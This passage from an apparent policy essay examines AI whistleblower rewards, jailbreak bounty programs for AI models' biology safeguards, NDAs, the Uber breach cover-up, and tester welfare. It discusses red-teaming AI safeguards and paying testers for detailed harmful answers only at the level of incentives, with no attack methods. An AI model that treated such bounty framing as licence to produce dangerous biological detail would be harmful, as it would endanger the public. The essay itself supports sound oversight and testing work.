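An AI insider could use either program in a few cases, such as if her company lied to investors or a government customer about its safety tests. California could reward other reports with a share of the penalties it collects under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and violations include failing to publish required documents and breaking the company's own safety framework. San Francisco Public Press reported that earlier versions of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

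If California used the SEC's threshold, an insider would get no award from a single maximum penalty, because the penalty is $1 million and awards require more than $1 million. The table shows the awards if California used the SEC's percentages without a threshold.

| Money collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| One maximum penalty, $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Two maximum penalties, $2 million | $200,000 | $600,000 |
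| One penalty at the earlier maximum, $10 million | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. For an award to match that, the state would have to collect $6.7 million if it paid out 30%, or $20 million if it paid out 10%. One report would have to lead to between seven and 20 maximum penalties.

The comparison is worse once it includes the odds. The virologist has already found the danger, so she doesn't have to spend money searching for it. If she cares only about money, she will report when her expected award (its probability times its size) exceeds her expected loss. If she has $2 million in equity and a 25% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $500,000. If there is a 20% chance that the state collects one maximum penalty and pays her 30% of it, her expected award is $60,000. Under the earlier maximum of $10 million, her expected award would be $600,000,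 and reporting would make financial sense.

European penalties would support much larger awards. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or 15 million euros if that is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and an award of even 10% of that would be $30 million.

### Should insiders be paid?

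The best reason to pay insiders is that they have information nobody else can get and give up more than anyone else to share it. Transformer notes that many serious risks could appear while a company is still using a model internally. Bounty hunters can't test a model at that stage. A reward could also cover losses that a court won't, such as years of difficulty finding another job in a small industry.

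Paying insiders a percentage of penalties works poorly for AI, because many of the most important findings don't involve a broken law. The virologist's managers may have acted recklessly without doing anything that carries a fine. She would then get nothing, while a colleague who reported a missing document could earn $300,000. An award also comes only after an investigation, which could take years, and she may need money in the month she is fired.

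Companies also have reasonable objections. Executives worry that staff could reveal trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. If a large reward made every colleague a potential informant, managers might show test results to fewer people, and fewer people would notice a danger. Critics would also question the motives of a paid witness. A reward program can partly address these concerns by paying only for reports to a government body that can keep secrets, and by giving credit for using the company's own channel first. The SEC already considers internal reporting when it sets an award.

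Gitau and colleagues suggest a different incentive, accelerated vesting. A company that retaliated would have to hand over equity the employee had not yet earned. Companies that didn't retaliate would pay nothing, and the penalty would grow with the company's value, unlike a $10,000 fine. The policy might tempt an employee who expects to be fired to file a weak report, so a court would still have to decide whether the report was reasonable and whether it led to the dismissal.

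Protecting insiders' equity should probably come before paying them awards. In the example above, removing the risk to the virologist's equity is worth $500,000 to her, more than eight times the expected award under SB 53. A fixed payment from an independent fund could then help with legal costs and lost income, whether or not the danger she reported was illegal.

### Legal and technical advice

Some of that help already exists. Gitau and colleagues describe the services of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that copublished their analysis. Its Contact Hub connects insiders with specialized lawyers and sources of financial support, often free of charge. The initiative also offers defense grants to AI whistleblowers and publishes advice on digital privacy.

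An insider should talk to a lawyer before she sends anything, because her legal protection can depend on who receives it. In California, the virologist would have a good claim to protection if she sent her finding to the attorney general, but she might have none if she sent it to a journalist or an outside evaluator. A lawyer can also check what she has signed and whether her visa or equity is at risk.

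The virologist may not be sure that her finding is serious enough to report. The initiative runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts whom they help choose. Insiders must not reveal confidential information, so she could ask how much a certain kind of laboratory advice would help a student, but could not show the expert the model's answers. The reply might give her what SB 53 requires, reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, or it might persuade her that the model had only repeated a textbook.

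## Checking for coercion, bought silence and perverse incentives

A company can pressure an insider by threatening her job. It has less power over an outsider like the virologist, who can usually refuse its money. But a bounty can still be unfair to her, or buy her silence about a danger to other people. Medical researchers have argued about similar problems for decades, because they pay volunteers to try new drugs and sometimes, in "challenge studies", to be deliberately infected with a disease.

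### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to another to obtain compliance. *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research* quotes this definition but notes that none is universally agreed. *Payment in challenge studies* uses a stricter test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, under which a proposal is coercive if it would leave someone worse off than she would otherwise be and she has no reasonable alternative to complying. An offer of money meets neither condition, because she can decline it and keep everything she had.

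By this test, a $50,000 reward for a jailbreak isn't coercive, however much the virologist wants it. A threat to close her account unless she signed an NDA could be coercive if her work depended on the account. OpenAI's exit agreements also look more like threats than offers, because they put at risk equity that staff had already earned. A bounty program would do something similar if it promised a reward in its published rules, received her report, and then refused to pay unless she signed an NDA.

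Undue inducement is an offer that distorts someone's judgment. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* distinguishes three worries: a large payment may make people underestimate the risks, lead them to hide facts that would disqualify them, or be so attractive that they can't really refuse. In a bounty, a tester might ignore signs of distress or hide a connection that would have disqualified her. Someone who earns $5,000 a year may also find the $50,000 prize hard to refuse.

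*Compensation for cures* replies that if people understand the risks, experts are in a poor position to decide how much money is too much for them. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports a related argument, that researchers can remedy each of these problems without removing the payment. This argument is fairly convincing for bounties, because a developer can explain the risks, check applicants' backgrounds and limit testing hours without reducing the prize.

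Exploitation means taking an unfair share of the gain from an arrangement, and it can happen even when both sides benefit. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes "ethics dumping", in which researchers work in poor places because small payments attract people with few other sources of cash. Bounties carry the same risk because they recruit worldwide. Lowering the prize to avoid undue inducement makes exploitation worse. *Payment in challenge studies* argues that exaggerated fears of coercion and inducement have led to unfairly low pay in medicine, and in most bounties too, underpayment is a more realistic danger than coercion or undue inducement.

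### Silence as a condition of payment

OpenAI and Anthropic both require testers to sign an NDA before joining a biology bounty. The best defense of this requirement is that publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, and that testers choose to apply and agree to keep it secret in return for a chance at a large reward.

Her consent isn't enough, because the people the jailbreak might harm haven't agreed to anything. She also signs before she starts, when she can't know how serious her findings will be. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* quotes the view that people should take part in research only when this is "consistent with their values and interests". A tester may be happy to keep a prompt secret but find months later that she is also hiding a failure she believes the public should know about. The NDA binds every participant, including testers who win nothing.

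A company can easily defend keeping the method secret, but it can't easily defend hiding the failure itself forever from everyone outside the company. In *Report Launch*, Yuan Stevens, who coauthored a study of bounty hunters, objected to an industry that "encloses flaws" in this way.

### How Uber used a bounty to hide a breach

In 2014, a hacker found a login key in code that the ride-hailing company Uber had left visible on GitHub. The hacker used it to download information on tens of thousands of drivers from Uber's storage on Amazon's servers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began to investigate. In 2015, Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He later testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data.

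In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more keys and did the same thing again. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeals court's opinion in the case that followed, reports that they took the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025) adds that they stole the personal details of 57 million customers.

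The hackers told Uber they expected a six-figure payment. Court documents quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, show that Uber's bug bounty had a nominal cap of $10,000 and had never paid anything close to $100,000. A prosecutor argued, according to Courthouse News, that the hackers had also broken one of the program's few firm rules, which excluded using an Amazon key to download data.

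Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin that December anyway, before it knew their real names. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed NDAs that described the hack as research under the bounty program and falsely stated that they had taken no data. The Department of Justice says Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". He told Uber's chief executive but not its general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the hackers had found some of it unencrypted.

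A new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. One of the hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025.

Sullivan's best argument was that people in his job believed a bounty agreement made the hackers' access legal. An article posted by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) reports his lawyer's claim that nobody had ever been prosecuted after such an agreement, and that Uber's own counsel had testified that payment made the access authorized. The court replied that access must be authorized when it happens, so the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". It added that if Uber had meant the NDA to clear the hackers,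 it would have accurately described what they did.

By this reasoning, if a court decided that jailbreaking an AI model without an invitation was unauthorized access, which is still uncertain, a later reward from the developer would not make it legal. The virologist would be safer joining a program before she tests, although McKeown left open whether a bounty can authorize access even in advance. She can take some comfort from McKeown's warning that if companies could change their terms retroactively, they could withdraw permission from a researcher who had already relied on it.

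Uber's payment was wrong because the company used the accompanying NDA to mislead a regulator and keep millions of people from learning that strangers had their data, not merely because there was an NDA. A developer would do nearly the same if it paid for a universal jailbreak, bound the finder to silence and then told a regulator that nobody had broken its safeguards.

### When the finder makes the threat

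During the appeal, one of the judges asked when a payment stops being a bug bounty and becomes "unauthorized hush money". McKeown warned that if companies could legalize a hack afterwards, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on a bounty agreement to protect themselves.

Most bargaining over a bounty is harmless. The virologist can ask whether a company pays for jailbreaks, argue that it rated her report too low, ask for more money, or say that she will publish a summary in 90 days. But she can't make publication depend on payment. "Pay me $20,000 or I'll post the jailbreak" is extortion, even though she could have asked for $20,000 or announced a publication date separately. It also meets Wertheimer's test with the company as the victim, because the company would be worse off than if she had never contacted it and may have no reasonable alternative to paying.

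A harder case is a finder who says, "I'll describe the jailbreak once we agree on a price." She has not threatened to publish, and consultants routinely sell their knowledge this way. But the company may reasonably wonder whether she will sell the jailbreak to somebody else if it refuses. In its bounty for software flaws, Anthropic forbids researchers to make disclosure conditional on payment, and its safe harbor covers only unconditional reports. A finder who wants that protection should send the full report before discussing money.

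That rule leaves her with nothing to bargain with, because once the company has the jailbreak, it can fix the problem and pay her whatever it likes. A developer that forbids finders from bargaining before they report therefore has a stronger duty to publish its prices and keep to them.

### Awards at the developer's discretion

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 people who hunt for software flaws to earn bounties, and 16 recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a report. Five thought companies might trick hunters to avoid paying. One described a pattern in which a company gets all the information it needs, fixes the bug, lowers the severity rating and stops answering. These are the hunters' own accounts, and some admitted that hunters also send unclear reports or misread the rules.

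The researchers also had 159 hunters rate the challenges they face, then estimated a weight π for each one. The probability that a hunter considers challenge *j* more serious than challenge *k* is

π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*)

When Akgul and colleagues had bug hunters compare the problems they face, slow or missing replies had the highest weight, at 0.130, followed by unsatisfactory responses at 0.120. Legal threats had a weight of only 0.028, so a hunter would rate poor responsiveness as a bigger problem than legal threats about 82% of the time (0.130 / 0.158). Safe harbors still matter, since six of the interviewees would not consider a program without one. The study recruited mainly people with published bug reports, so it probably missed many who had given up.

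Anthropic and OpenAI both keep this kind of discretion in their biology bounties. They have good reasons not to publish everything. Testers may exploit a rubric they know, and no rubric can anticipate every kind of jailbreak. A company that underpays will also get a bad reputation and lose its best testers.

However, reputation works only if testers can share their experiences. Ten of the interviewed hunters said they used published reports to judge a program before joining it, and an NDA removes that information. Discretion is therefore more dangerous in a secret program than in an open one. A developer could keep its questions and rubric private but publish what it pays for each level of success, and allow the independent appeals that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend.

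Bounty platforms already offer mediation, but they generally can't overrule the company. Interviewees reported more bad experiences with mediation than good ones, and four considered the platforms biased toward the companies that pay them. Akgul and colleagues suggest that platforms publish mediation outcomes, or insure hunters against companies that reject the result. They also raise the possibility of letting platforms make the final decision on payment.

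### Many searchers, few prizes

In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens compare bounty hunting to piecework, which pays workers per item rather than for their time. Their study draws on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University institute that hosted a launch event. They found that companies welcome a diverse group of hackers but deny them the job security and access that in-house security staff have. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* reports that Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty, has also criticized what she calls exploitative labor practices in the industry.

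A few people win a large share of the rewards. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that most participants had sold only one or two bugs, while the top 1% on HackerOne (six people) had earned 161 bounties. The top seven people in Facebook's program had found 274 bugs, an average of 39 each. These figures are old and cover software, but AI contests with a single large prize are likely to be at least as unequal.

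The strongest reply to these criticisms is that hunters get more than money from the work. Fourteen of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed mentioned flexible hours, and respondents to the larger survey ranked learning as the second most important benefit. Many hunters also have other income. Four interviewees kept a full-time job for financial stability, and one who could have earned "over 150 grand" from bounties considered the payments too irregular to live on. People in that position are not being coerced, but someone who chooses the work freely can still get too small a share of what it is worth.

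A developer can pay testers for their time without spending more. Suppose 50 testers compete for a single $50,000 prize and each works for 40 hours. 49 of them earn nothing. With the same budget, the developer could pay every tester $20 an hour for the first 20 hours, for a total of $20,000, and offer a $30,000 prize. Everyone would then earn at least $400. The developer would have to check usage logs to make sure that people were testing, and the smaller prize might put off some professionals.

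Cheap outside labor can also give a developer less reason to test its own products. Ellis and Stevens warn that badly designed bounties can support a business model of "rapid iteration and perpetual beta", in which companies release unfinished software and rely on hackers to find the faults. Moussouris thinks an organization should be able to find the cause of a bug, patch it and test the patch before it starts paying freelancers. This advice matters even more for dangerous capabilities, because no patch can take back instructions that a model has already given to an attacker.

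### Paying for dangerous answers

Anthropic tells researchers in its software bounty not to exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. But in its biology bounty, the company pays on a sliding scale for how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are, so testers earn more by collecting more dangerous material.

Paying more for detailed answers makes sense because a vague answer doesn't show that a jailbreak would help anyone, and a developer that paid for vague answers would spend its money on harmless failures. But the reward can stop rising once an answer has enough detail to prove the point. Developers can also require testers to delete any answers they have saved.

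A developer could run some tests without dangerous material. It could train a copy of its classifier to block a harmless technical subject, such as cheese making, and pay testers to get detailed answers about that subject. This would not replace the real test, because some jailbreaks may work only on biology, but people could practice on the harmless version and the developer could admit far more of them.

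Other incentives are easier to correct. Someone paid per report may split one flaw into several, so Anthropic pays a single bounty for all software vulnerabilities with the same cause. But strict rules can backfire. Two of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might not report a potential bug if they expected a dispute over whether it was in scope. Another said frustration with a program made exploiting bugs more tempting.

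### Distress among testers

Red teamers who look for violent or hateful output have to invent cruel scenarios and then read what the model writes. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that red teamers, unlike content moderators, help create the material they review. The paper cites reports of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and "moral injury", the guilt or shame that can follow when people act against their moral beliefs.

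Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character whenever she answered a question wrongly. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

It is unclear how common serious distress is. The red teamers Anthropic surveyed felt positive about their tasks, although a company's own survey may miss people who have left. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described such research as limited. Laboratory instructions are probably less upsetting to read than descriptions of torture. But a biology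 tester may worry about what she now knows, and an NDA may keep her from talking about it.

OpenAI's guidance on outside red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Bounty hunters are less likely than employees to get this support, because they usually work alone and have no employer. At a minimum, a program should warn applicants about what they will read, let them stop or change subjects without losing their place in the program, and exempt conversations with a therapist from the NDA.

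### Terms to look for in a contract

Five terms would address most of these problems. The table compares them with the rules Anthropic published in March 2026 for its biology bounty.

| Term | Anthropic's biology bounty |
|---|---|
| Secrecy ends on a stated date | No date; testers need express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed |
| Testers may inform regulators | No exception for regulators in the published rules |
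| Published criteria for payment | In part: up to $35,000, on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy, but with an internal rubric |
| An independent appeal | None described |
| Payment for time | None, although testers get free access to a model for authorized testing |

The program meets only one of the five, and only in part. The NDA itself may contain an exception for regulators, so an applicant should ask to see it before signing. Testers are at least allowed to tell people they took part, which could help them find work. But they need Anthropic's permission to publish their own discoveries, while Anthropic can indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

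The lack of an expiry date is especially hard to defend given how Anthropic treats other companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, starting with reports it sends in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other people's AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Outsiders can rediscover jailbreaks too. The wording of a jailbreak could stay secret for longer, but 30 days after the repair, testers could safely be allowed to say that a safeguard had failed.

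A tester with little bargaining power should first ask for the right to inform regulators. An honest developer would give up almost nothing by agreeing, and regulators could then check the company's claims about its safeguards. If Anthropic refused, the virologist could still report her jailbreak without joining the program. Anthropic invites anyone who finds a jailbreak to email the details, but it doesn't promise to pay for them.
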